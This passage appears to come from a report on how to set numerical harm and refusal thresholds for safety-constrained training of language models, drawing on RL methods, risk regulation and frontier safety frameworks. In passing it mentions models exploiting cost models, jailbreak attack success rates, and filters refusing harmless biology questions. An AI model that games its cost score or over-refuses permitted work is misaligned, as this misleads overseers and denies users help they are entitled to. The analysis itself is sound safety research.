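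A useful registration has to cover more than d. If a developer commits to "expected cost at most −3" but can still retrain the cost model, change the prompts or pick among ten training runs, the commitment rules out very little. The registration would also need to name the version of the cost model, the source of the prompts and the share that are harmless, the statistic, the reference model, the limit on over-refusal and the rule for choosing the final version. It would also need to say what happens if the model fails. The prompts should stay secret until the test, ideally held by someone outside the team, because developers can train the model on any prompts they can see.

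## Choosing a threshold from trade-off curves, prices and demonstrations

Registering a threshold in advance stops a developer from moving it later, but the developer still has to choose it. Some methods base the choice on data about how much each possible limit would reduce usefulness, when a score stops tracking what it should measure, or how people who already respect a limit behave.

### Training for every threshold at once

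Most constrained methods need the threshold before training starts, so testing a different one means retraining. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) uses budgeted Markov decision processes, in which the threshold, called a budget, is an input to the policy. At each step, the policy takes the current state and budget and chooses an action and a budget for the next step. Training runs start with random budgets from the whole permitted range, so the agent learns both cautious and reward-seeking behaviour. The trained policy covers every threshold in that range, and a designer can change the threshold while the system is running.

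To choose an action, the method compares the available options by expected cost and expected reward and keeps those on the upper edge of the trade-off curve. If the threshold d lies between the costs c₁ and c₂ of two neighbouring options, the policy mixes them and picks the costlier one with probability

p = (d − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

In the three-answer example, the options are refusal (cost −4, reward 0), partial help (cost −1, reward 2) and harmful compliance (cost 5, reward 3). With a threshold of 0, the probability of harmful compliance is 1/6. With a threshold of −3, the probability of partial help is 1/3. These are the same policies as before.

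Between costs of −4 and −1, reward rises by 2/3 of a point per unit of cost, and after that by only 1/6. Someone looking at the curve would probably choose −1, where it bends. That is a good choice here because the model then gives no harmful answers. But the bend depends on the rewards as much as on the harm. If harmful compliance had a reward above 6, partial help would lie below the straight line from refusal to compliance, and the bend would disappear. The best policy at every limit between −4 and 5 would then mix refusals with harmful answers, even though those answers would be just as harmful as before.

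Carrara and colleagues tested their method on simulated spoken dialogue and simulated driving. The training procedure converged in their experiments, but they couldn't prove that it always does. Seeing the whole curve also makes it easy to pick a threshold that makes the results look good, so a developer should test that threshold on new prompts.

### What each limit costs

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents LARA, a method that estimates the multiplier λ for the developer's chosen threshold without retraining the language model. In its simplest version, the system samples several answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost.

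The calculation relies on the penalty for drifting from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy for a given λ reweights the original model's answers:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp((reward − λ · cost) / β)

One batch of sampled answers is therefore enough to estimate the average cost at any λ. This average never increases as λ rises, so a binary search finds the λ at which the average equals d. The paper used 2,000 BeaverTails prompts with 20 answers each. The table shows its results for Llama-3.2-3B at several limits, with the system choosing among 20 answers.

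| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | none | impossible |

A limit of −3 doesn't lower the reward, because choosing by reward alone already gives an average of −3.50. Once the limit is tighter than that average, each further step lowers the reward, net of the drift penalty, by more than the last. The multiplier is the slope of the trade-off curve, so the table also gives a range for each drop. If the estimates are accurate, the drop is between 0.07 and 0.15 points when the limit tightens from −3.75 to −4, and between 0.4 and 4.3 points when it tightens from −4.25 to −4.5.

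The multiplier λ jumps at −4.5 because by then the system chooses almost entirely among the lowest-cost answers, so lowering the average cost a little more takes a huge increase in λ. A developer can infer from a sudden rise like this that the limit is close to the lowest average cost the model can reach. A single multiplier is harder to interpret, because doubling all the reward scores doubles it and doubling all the cost scores halves it. Multipliers can be compared only if they come from the same pair of reward and cost models.

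LARA found the right multiplier, λ, in the paper's tests on Llama and Qwen2.5-3B. Smaller values broke the limit, while larger ones met it but gave up more reward than necessary. It's less clear that the multiplier made the answers safer. LARA's answers had the best balance of reward and cost among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, as scored by the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, although Safe RLHF itself did better. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the Llama answers hardly changed, whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2.

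The paper's explanation is that GPT-4o-mini mixes up helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges. This is plausible, but the judges that recorded an improvement come from the project whose data trained LARA's own scores, so they may share those scores' errors. Human ratings would be needed to tell whether λ reduced harm or only the measured cost.

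### Letting the price move the limit

*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) uses the price of a limit to adjust the limit. The designer states a preferred limit, and training relaxes it if meeting it would worsen the main objective too much.

Let V(d) be the highest expected reward possible under the limit d. Relaxing the limit by u raises the reward to V(d + u), but the designer also sets a penalty h(u) that grows with the relaxation. The best relaxation maximises

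V(d + u) − h(u)

At the maximum, relaxing slightly further would add as much penalty as reward. The extra reward per unit is the slope of V, which is the multiplier, so the condition is

h′(u) = λ(d + u)

where h′(u) is the marginal penalty and λ(d + u) is the multiplier at the relaxed limit. During training, the algorithm increases u when the multiplier is larger than the marginal penalty and decreases it when the multiplier is smaller.

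In the three-answer example with d = −3, consider a penalty of u²/2, which has marginal value u. The multiplier is 2/3 at every limit between −4 and −1, so u = 2/3 and the limit moves to about −2.33. The reward rises by 2/3 × 2/3, from 0.67 to 1.11, and the model refuses 44% of the time instead of 67%. The method can also replace an impossible limit with one the model can meet. For example, a limit of −5 would move to −4, where the model always refuses.

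The answer depends heavily on the choice of penalty. If the penalty is (k/2)u², its marginal value is ku, so the condition above gives a relaxation of λ/k. The table shows the results for the same starting limit of −3.

| Penalty | Final limit | Expected reward | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| no relaxation allowed | −3 | 0.67 | refuses 67%, otherwise partial help |
| 2u² | −2.83 | 0.78 | refuses 61%, otherwise partial help |
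| u²/2 | −2.33 | 1.11 | refuses 44%, otherwise partial help |
| u²/4 | −1.67 | 1.56 | refuses 22%, otherwise partial help |
| u²/8 | −1 | 2 | always partial help |
| u²/40 | 0.33 | 2.22 | complies harmfully 22%, otherwise partial help |

The data give no reason to prefer one row over another. The designer has to choose the penalty and still has to choose a starting limit. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro, 2024) applied the method to forecasting errors, tried six starting limits and reported results for the best one.

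Quadratic penalties have another drawback for safety. Their derivative is zero at u = 0, so they relax any limit with a positive price. Suppose the designer starts with a limit of −1, at which the model always gives partial help. The penalty u²/2 raises the limit by 1/6, and the model begins to comply harmfully about 3% of the time.

A linear penalty γu relaxes the limit only if the multiplier is above γ, and Boero and colleagues' cap on multipliers has the same effect. But the relaxation can be all or nothing. In the example with d = −3, any γ above 2/3 leaves the limit unchanged, while a γ of 0.65 moves it all the way to −1.

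Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon tested their method on image classifiers that many separate clients train together without pooling their data. The limit required each client's loss to stay close to the average. They ranked the clients by accuracy and compared clients of equal rank under relaxed and strict limits. Between 77% and 94% of clients did better with relaxed limits, but the largest gain in any setting was 4.8 percentage points and the largest loss was 23.3. The method relaxed the limits most for clients with many examples of the rarer classes, because their limits were the hardest to meet.

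If the clients were groups of users and the loss measured harm, the method would give the least protection to the groups that are hardest to protect. Some outlying clients also exceeded strict limits by a wide margin on new data, so a limit that training can barely meet may protect people less than it seems to.

Later papers apply the idea to other kinds of training. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) searches for a policy and its limits together when nobody has set the limits before training. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the rule to fine-tuning language models with a limit on each sample. With a quadratic penalty, it relaxes the limits most where enforcing them would hurt the training objective most. In a safety dataset, these could be the limits on requests for which harmful answers earn the most reward.

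### Setting limits where a score stops working

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues looked for a point in measures of usefulness similar to Ray and colleagues' saturation point for safety. They call it the proxy point, the value beyond which raising a score further makes the real quality worse.

The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the line resembled what the person had said, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics as a proxy for human judgement. When they trained on either score alone, this average rose and then fell.

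They then used the proxy points as thresholds. Their best method kept both scores at these thresholds while holding the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2. It produced better text than ordinary training with fixed weights when both methods had ten preliminary runs for tuning. Because the two scores affect each other, the researchers also estimated the best pair of thresholds jointly. This pair differed from the separate proxy points and worked better.

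Moskovitz and colleagues also tested their choice of thresholds, which the work on −3 and 25 did not do. With thresholds 10% lower, quality improved faster but levelled off sooner. With thresholds 10% higher, training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful, and quality was worse. This is direct evidence that the chosen thresholds were close to the best ones for this task. They also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run, to avoid the preliminary runs. This saved a lot of computation, but the search sometimes settled on a pair that was better than similar pairs but not the best overall.

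A safety team could do something similar by having people label answers from versions of a model with different average costs. If the share of harmful answers stops falling once the average cost drops below −5, for example, a stricter limit would probably only reward answers that exploit the cost model. The team can check this limit against evidence, which it can't do with a penalty for relaxation.

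The method still doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable. If 8% of answers are harmful at the point where the cost model stops working, the team needs a better cost model, and setting the threshold there would not make the 8% acceptable. The method also needs some access to the true measure, which for harm means paying for human labels. The only evidence so far comes from one small, old model and scores unrelated to safety.

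### What expert behaviour reveals

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from demonstrations. It usually assumes the reward is known and looks for ways experts could have earned more of it but didn't. If delivery drivers are paid by the trip but still slow down near schools, some constraint probably explains it. The algorithm then looks for a cost function under which the experts' behaviour is acceptable but the more rewarding alternatives are not. Baert and colleagues' work on hard and soft constraints belongs to this field.

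When the limit is on something an observer can count, the experts' average equals their threshold only if they are good at the job and would earn more by being less careful. Suppose that skilled operators of a warehouse robot average three minor collisions a day. Three may be the most they would accept. But they might accept ten and have no reason to cause the other seven, or they might want none and be unable to avoid three.

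If the cost function is also unknown, the demonstrations can't determine the threshold at all without further assumptions. For any positive number a and any number b, the requirement

E[c] ≤ d

allows the same policies as

E[a·c + b] ≤ a·d + b

In the three-answer example, the costs are −4, −1 and 5, and the threshold is 0. Doubling each number and adding 3 gives costs of −5, 1 and 13 and a threshold of 3. An expert who complies harmfully one time in six exactly meets both constraints, so we couldn't tell whether the threshold is 0 or 3 however long we watched that expert.

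Demonstrations also give little information about options that experts never choose. Suppose the algorithm already has the correct threshold of 0 and the correct costs for partial help and compliance. The expert never refuses, so the cost of refusal could be anything above −13. If it were lower, the expert could have earned more reward by mixing refusals with harmful answers.

To set the scale, someone has to add information, for instance by counting each collision as 1 or asking people which outcomes are unacceptable. Observing experts who work under several known limits would also help.

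### Thresholds learned from judgements

Li and colleagues' preference-based constraint inference learns the cost and the threshold together from human labels. People label which of two runs is safer and whether each run is safe. As in Safe RLHF, the safe-or-unsafe labels fix the zero point of the cost, which serves as the threshold.

That isn't enough to get the average right. Suppose one cost model gives two safe runs −1 each and an unsafe run +1, for an average of −1/3. Another gives the safe runs the same scores but the unsafe run +4, for an average of +2/3. Both models rank and classify all three runs correctly, but the robot meets its limit only under the first.

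To fix this, Li and colleagues add a "dead zone" above the threshold. The Safe RLHF loss pushes the scores of unsafe runs above 0, while theirs pushes them above a positive number δ, which raises the average score whenever there are unsafe runs. As the robot trains, the method adjusts δ so that the share of runs with positive scores matches the share labelled unsafe. The table compares this method with the Safe RLHF loss. Accuracy is the share of runs that each cost model classified correctly.

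| Task | True limit | True cost, Safe RLHF loss | True cost, dead zone | Accuracy, Safe RLHF loss | Accuracy, dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 85% | 87% |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 84% | 86% |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 82% | 80% |

The dead zone brought all three robots within their limits, but the accuracy columns don't show this. On Button, the robot trained with the slightly less accurate cost model met its limit, while the one trained with the more accurate model exceeded its limit by 27%. Researchers who report only how well a cost model classifies cases, as Dai and colleagues did, therefore can't tell whether its zero works as a threshold for the average.

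A simulator generated the robotics labels, without errors, from the true costs and limits. The experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a threshold from consistent labels, but it doesn't show that people's judgements reflect a consistent threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume noise-free feedback. They also compared starting values of δ by how closely the learned costs resembled the true ones, which would be impossible in real use.

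Each label also applies to a single run, while the constraint limits the average over runs. Someone who rejects every run with more than 20 collisions might be unhappy with a robot that averages 20.

### Whether cheap or customary limits are acceptable

A common objection is that these methods find a limit that is easy to meet or customary and present it as safe. There is good evidence that they find such limits. The LARA paper used a limit of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, and explains that Llama's average cost was already low while Qwen needed a "more permissive threshold". The model with the worse starting score therefore got the looser limit. The paper's table of multipliers shows that −4 affects the model's behaviour and that the model can meet it. The same is true of −3.75 and −4.25, so the table doesn't show that −4 was a principled choice, although the paper presents it as doing so.

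Resilient learning has the same weakness, because it relaxes a limit more when harmful answers are more rewarding. In the three-answer example with d = 0 and the penalty u²/2, the model complies harmfully 19% of the time. If greater demand raises the reward for harmful compliance from 3 to 5, the share rises to 25%, even though the answer is no more dangerous.

A low price can still be a good reason to tighten a limit. In the example, moving from 0 to −1 removes every harmful answer and lowers reward by only a sixth of a point, so keeping the looser limit would be hard to defend. A high price is a much weaker reason to loosen a limit, because it may mean either that the limit is too strict or that the system isn't ready for the task. Resilient learning uses prices only to loosen limits, since u can't be negative.

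The objection about custom applies more to demonstrations than to judgements. Experts may work under time pressure, or may not be the people who get hurt, and an algorithm that copies their tolerance for harm will copy the effects of both. People who label outcomes can say what they would accept even if current practice falls short of it, but their answers are only as good as their understanding of the consequences.

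Trade-off curves can narrow the choice of threshold. For the Llama model in the LARA experiments, any limit looser than about −3.5 reduces safety without increasing reward, and limits of −5 or tighter can't be met. Choosing a limit between these values requires an estimate of how much harm each would allow, which the prices don't provide.

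## Deriving a threshold from the harm that is tolerable

Trade-off curves show how much usefulness a model loses under a given limit. To find out how much harm the limit allows, a developer has to estimate how many real-world frauds, injuries and deaths would result from a given rate of harmful answers on a test. The developer can also do this calculation in reverse, starting with a tolerable amount of harm and working out the threshold.

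### The chain from tolerable harm to a rate

The harm that a chatbot's answers add each day is roughly

added harm = N · s · r · u · v

Here N is the number of prompts a day, s is the share of them that seek harm, and r is the share of those that get a harmful answer. u is the increase in the chance of harm that one such answer causes, and v is the severity of the harm. To find u, the developer has to subtract the chance that the user would have caused the harm without the answer. If 0.4% of people who get a harmful answer go on to cause harm, and 0.3% of the same group would have done so with only a search engine, u is 0.1 percentage points.

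Suppose that a chatbot receives 100 million prompts a day and that one in 1,000 seeks harm, which makes 100,000 harm-seeking prompts. With a harmful-answer rate of 2.45%, the rate Dai and colleagues found for their final model, the chatbot gives 2,450 harmful answers a day. If the developer would tolerate only ten, the rate has to satisfy

r ≤ 10 / 100,000 = 0.01%

which is 245 times lower.

A tolerance of ten harmful answers doesn't measure how much harm people would suffer. If the public would instead tolerate ten additional harmful acts a year, the permitted rate depends on u.

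| Increase in the chance of harm per harmful answer (u) | Added harmful acts a year at a rate of 2.45% | Highest rate that allows ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 8,900 | 0.0027% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 890 | 0.027% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 89 | 0.27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 9 | 2.7% |

A model with a 2.45% rate meets the threshold in the last row, but its rate is about 900 times the threshold in the first. An error in u changes the threshold by the same factor.

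The formula also treats every prompt as a separate attempt, but a determined person can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2.45% chance of success, someone who asks 28 times has an even chance of getting a harmful answer. At 0.01%, it would take about 6,900 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from refusals. For harms that a single person could cause, the share of people who eventually get a harmful answer is therefore a better measure than the share of prompts that produce one.

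A fixed rate also allows more harm as use grows. If the chatbot's traffic doubles, the rate has to halve to keep the total at ten.

### Which links have evidence

| Link | Assumed value | What a developer can know |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a day | 100 million | an exact count from logs |
| Share that seek harm | 1 in 1,000 | an estimate from reviewed samples, which depends on the definition of harm |
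| Harmful-answer rate | 2.45% | a measurement, valid for particular prompts and a particular judge |
| Chance of harm with the answer | 0.4% | mostly a guess |
| Chance of harm without it | 0.3% | partly testable by comparing people with and without the model |
| Severity | one harmful act | records for common harms such as fraud, guesses for catastrophes |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table, where the steps in the chain happen outside the developer's own systems. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that few past incidents exist to learn from, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points.

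Breaking a harmful act into stages makes the guesses easier to examine. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Small effects can compound across the stages. If a model raises the chance of completing each stage from 50% to 60%, and the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% to 7.8%. An assessor who looked at only one stage could think the model made little difference.

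Estimating what the user could have done anyway depends on how the baseline is defined, as well as on evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers compare their models with several baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If five companies release equally capable models, each can truthfully claim that its own model adds almost nothing, because the other four would have given the same answer, even though the five together may have added a great deal. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, avoids this problem.

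### From a rate to a training threshold

If the cost is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the tolerable rate of harmful answers can serve as the threshold. On a dataset of harm-seeking prompts, the limit of 0.01% gives d = 0.0001. On a dataset that resembles everyday traffic, where only one prompt in 1,000 seeks harm, the same tolerance gives d = 0.0000001, or one in ten million.

The rate can't be converted into a threshold for Safe RLHF's average score in the same way. A single response with a 0.01% probability of being harmful scores about −9.2, but an average of −9.2 wouldn't guarantee that rate, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones.

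Training doesn't have to achieve the whole reduction. If a model gives harmful answers to 2.45% of harm-seeking prompts and a filter misses 0.4% of those answers, the rate that reaches users is 0.0098%, just inside the limit. The developer could then leave the training threshold at 2.45%.

This works only if the filter is that reliable on the harmful answers the model still gives after training. Lee and colleagues found that different judges tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the filter may miss more of these. If the filter in the example misses 2% of the model's harmful answers instead of 0.4%, 49 a day reach users. A developer who relies on a filter therefore has to measure its miss rate on the trained model's harmful answers.

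### How other fields justified their numbers

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks society already accepted. He compared the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, and that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

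The approach assumes that people are content with the risks they live with. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) examined Starr's results and noted that surveys were another way to learn what people prefer. In a survey published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of a civic organisation, the League of Women Voters, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought the current risks were too high. A small sample from one organisation can't represent a country, but the result shows why accident statistics are poor evidence that people consent to a risk.

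Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk still matters for AI. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad climbing advice has at least chosen to use the chatbot, while the victim of a fraud that a chatbot helped plan has not chosen to take any risk. A single limit on harmful answers treats the two cases alike.

British regulators were unusually open about their reasoning. In February 1988, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a document on tolerable nuclear risk, which compared the risks of nuclear power with other risks and described how the industry was reducing them. HSE was responding to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station. HSE later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), after a consultation that drew over 150 responses.

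In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the three regions into which this framework divides risk. Risk is unacceptable in the top region and broadly acceptable in the bottom one. Between them is a region that a single threshold d lacks, where risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, this usually means reducing risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

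The figures below, which come from Koessler and colleagues' review of other industries, show how different the resulting standards are.

| Field | Standard | Who set it | Basis or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear power | a risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | the nuclear regulator | comparison with other risks |
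| US aviation | at most one failure that prevents safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours | Federal Aviation Administration | past accident rates |
| Dutch nuclear power | 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths | the nuclear regulator | large accidents are worse than their death toll alone suggests |
| International shipping | a target ratio of risk to benefit | International Maritime Organization | aviation strikes an acceptable balance, and revenue measures benefit |

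The aviation figure is the closest model for an AI threshold because it comes from dividing a total tolerable accident rate among possible failures. According to European certification guidance, there was historically about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which left one accident per ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours.

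The assumption of 100 failures was arbitrary, but anyone can see it and work out what would happen if it were wrong. An AI developer could divide a tolerable total among types of harm in the same way. But AI lacks the long accident record that aviation started from, and AI developers can't show that a system meets the target by combining the measured failure rates of separate parts, as aviation engineers can.

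Other standards have weaker foundations. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied thresholds from other industries or countries, much as AI researchers copied the limit of 25. The limit on radiation exposure at work also had tentative origins. In 1983, a Royal Society study group concluded that a yearly risk of death at work of 1 in 1,000 "might be acceptable". According to radiation safety guidance from the University of Glasgow, the international body that recommends dose limits took note of this conclusion when it set them.

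Regulators also disagree about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in the UK to 1 in 100 billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. It is hard to see how the difference between these activities could justify a 100,000-fold difference in probability. Anyone who borrows a number from another field can therefore find one to support almost any threshold.

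### What AI developers and regulators have set

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold for advanced AI. A compute threshold applies to the amount of computation used in training, a capability threshold to what the model can do, and a risk threshold to the likelihood and severity of harm. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

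The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, also relies mostly on capabilities. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies define their own measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. They must explain why these tiers keep risk acceptable and add a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in capability and safeguards that fail. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, and then compare these estimates with the tiers, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But the estimates can be qualitative, such as "moderate", and the chapter's rules for accepting risk don't specify a numerical level of harm.

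OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) follows this approach. OpenAI counts an incident as severe if, for example, it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but gives no probability at which the risk of such an incident becomes unacceptable. It divides capabilities into tiers. One tier for biological and chemical weapons begins when a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline is at least fixed. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a new tier, it may treat the model as if it had. Whether the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels" is a matter of judgement.

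xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) came closest to setting a numerical safety constraint. A system could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. Both limits applied to the finished system, including any filters, and xAI gave no reason for either number.

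Under the 1-in-20 limit, a chatbot that received 1,000 restricted questions a day could answer almost 50 of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much the answers would help someone cause harm, which xAI didn't estimate. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version of the framework with the same limits, objected that xAI hadn't said whether the limit applied to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and called the limits "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. The criticism of the numbers is fair, but outsiders could make it only because xAI had published them.

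xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June, gives neither number in its criteria for accepting risk. The decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This may be more sensible than a bare limit of 1 in 2 on a test of honesty, but it is much harder for anyone outside xAI to check.

None of these documents derives a numerical training constraint from a tolerable level of harm. Ziosi and colleagues say more generally that it is hard to justify how strong a particular safeguard should be, because companies use capabilities as a stand-in for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% for setting a risk tolerance, and recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity.

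### A budget for refusals

A limit derived only from harm does not account for the people whose harmless requests the system refuses. xAI's test set included harmless biology and chemistry questions, but xAI set no limit on how many a system could refuse.

Anthropic has published figures that could serve as a starting point. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested filters that check both prompts and answers, mainly for help with weapons of mass destruction. On 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of ordinary traffic, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured this increase after building the filters, so it shows what is achievable. The team did not derive it as a limit from the harm that refusals cause.

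At 100 million prompts a day, raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points means about 380,000 more refusals a day. If the same filters also cut harmful answers from 2,450 a day to ten, there would be about 156 additional refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If the filters prevented only harmful answers about weapons, and 25 of the 2,450 were about weapons, there would be more than 15,000. Many people would accept that many refusals to keep a model from helping someone start a pandemic, but hardly anyone would accept them to prevent an insult. The limit on refusals therefore has to depend on the type of harm, just as the limit on harmful answers does.

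The average over all traffic can also hide which users receive the additional refusals. If biology questions make up 2% of traffic and all the additional refusals fall on them, the system refuses 19% more of those questions. Students and medical researchers would notice this even if most users didn't. A separate limit on refusals of harmless questions close to the restricted subject would protect them better than a limit on the overall average.

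### Whether rare catastrophes allow a meaningful number

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers a year that could help someone cause a pandemic, and that a pandemic would kill a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year if each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic, and one death a year if the chance is one in a billion. No feasible experiment could distinguish between these two chances, but the tolerable rate of harmful answers is 1,000 times higher at the lower chance.

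Critics of numerical thresholds point to this problem. Koessler and colleagues support such thresholds but accept that risk estimates are unreliable for rare catastrophes and can leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. They also warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Companies can do this easily because the uncertainty lets them choose the more convenient of two defensible guesses. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that are hard to quantify.

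The main argument for fixing a number in advance is that a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down. Writing it down beforehand makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. A number also lets the company compare dangers. Without a common scale, the company might spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while accepting a much larger risk from biological weapons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) makes a related point about risk tiers, arguing that defining "unacceptable" forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

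The case for using numbers is much stronger for common harms than for catastrophes. A developer can count reports of fraud, see whether they fall when the harmful-answer rate does, and correct a bad estimate of u. With a pandemic, the first correction could come too late. A rough calculation can still help with catastrophes, since a model that looks too dangerous even under optimistic guesses shouldn't be released. But if a model passes under pessimistic guesses, that is weaker evidence, because the calculation may have left out the way the catastrophe would happen.

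For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A high estimate could trigger more tests or a report to the regulator, for example, instead of automatically stopping a release. Similarly, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has numerical targets for fault frequencies, radiation doses and risks, and its guidance on them is meant to support inspectors' judgement. This approach is reasonable while the estimates are so poor, but it also makes it easier for a company to explain away an inconvenient result.

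### Who should set the number

At present, the companies decide how much harm is tolerable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who would suffer most from a mistake have no say in these decisions.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company gains from a looser limit but bears only part of the harm. Regulators can also consult the public, as HSE did, and set stricter limits where people are more vulnerable. US rules for oil and gas facilities set stricter limits for schools, hospitals and prisons.

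The objections to having regulators set the tolerable level of harm are mostly practical. Regulators would need access to company data and enough expertise to check the companies' estimates or make their own. A number written into law could also become outdated as models and their uses change. These are good reasons to let companies propose estimates and choose safeguards, but not to let them decide how much harm the public should tolerate, because that decision depends on values, and engineers have no special authority over those.

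A national regulator has limited authority too, because people use the same model around the world and the risk one country tolerates may expose people in another to harm. Whoever sets the limit also has to decide whether it applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten companies are each allowed to add ten harmful acts a year, the public has to tolerate a hundred a year.

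## How much testing a threshold needs

A limit on harm covers every prompt that users will send, but a developer can test a model on only a sample of them. Even if the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones, a model can meet the limit on the sample by luck and exceed it in use.

The gap can be wider for the prompts used in training, because training fits the model to them. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, proved that a constraint met on N training samples holds on new data to within a slack ε, with probability 1 − δ, if N is at least a constant times

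(D + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where D measures how flexible the family of models is. Halving the slack takes about four times the data. For a large neural network, D is so big that the formula is no practical guide. Developers can avoid the problem by finishing training first and then testing on prompts that played no part in it. The model is then fixed, so its flexibility no longer matters. The same goes for LARA, which picks its multiplier on one set of prompts and needs another to check the result.

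### Counting clean trials

If a model gives harmful answers at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A limit of 0.01%, the rate worked out earlier from a tolerance of ten harmful answers a day, requires about 30,000 trials without a harmful answer. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier used test sets of 700 prompts. Even with no harmful answers, a test of that size can't support a limit below 0.43%.

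A larger test can allow a few harmful answers and still support the same limit.

| Limit to support | Trials if none is harmful | Trials if one is | Trials if two are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

These figures follow from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact range for a proportion. The lower end of that range is zero when a test finds no harmful answers, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If 700 prompts produce no harmful answers, the model could be perfectly safe, or it could give a harmful answer 0.4% of the time.

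A model has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If its true rate of harmful answers is 0.005%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without one. For a 95% chance, its rate would have to be about 1/58 of the limit.

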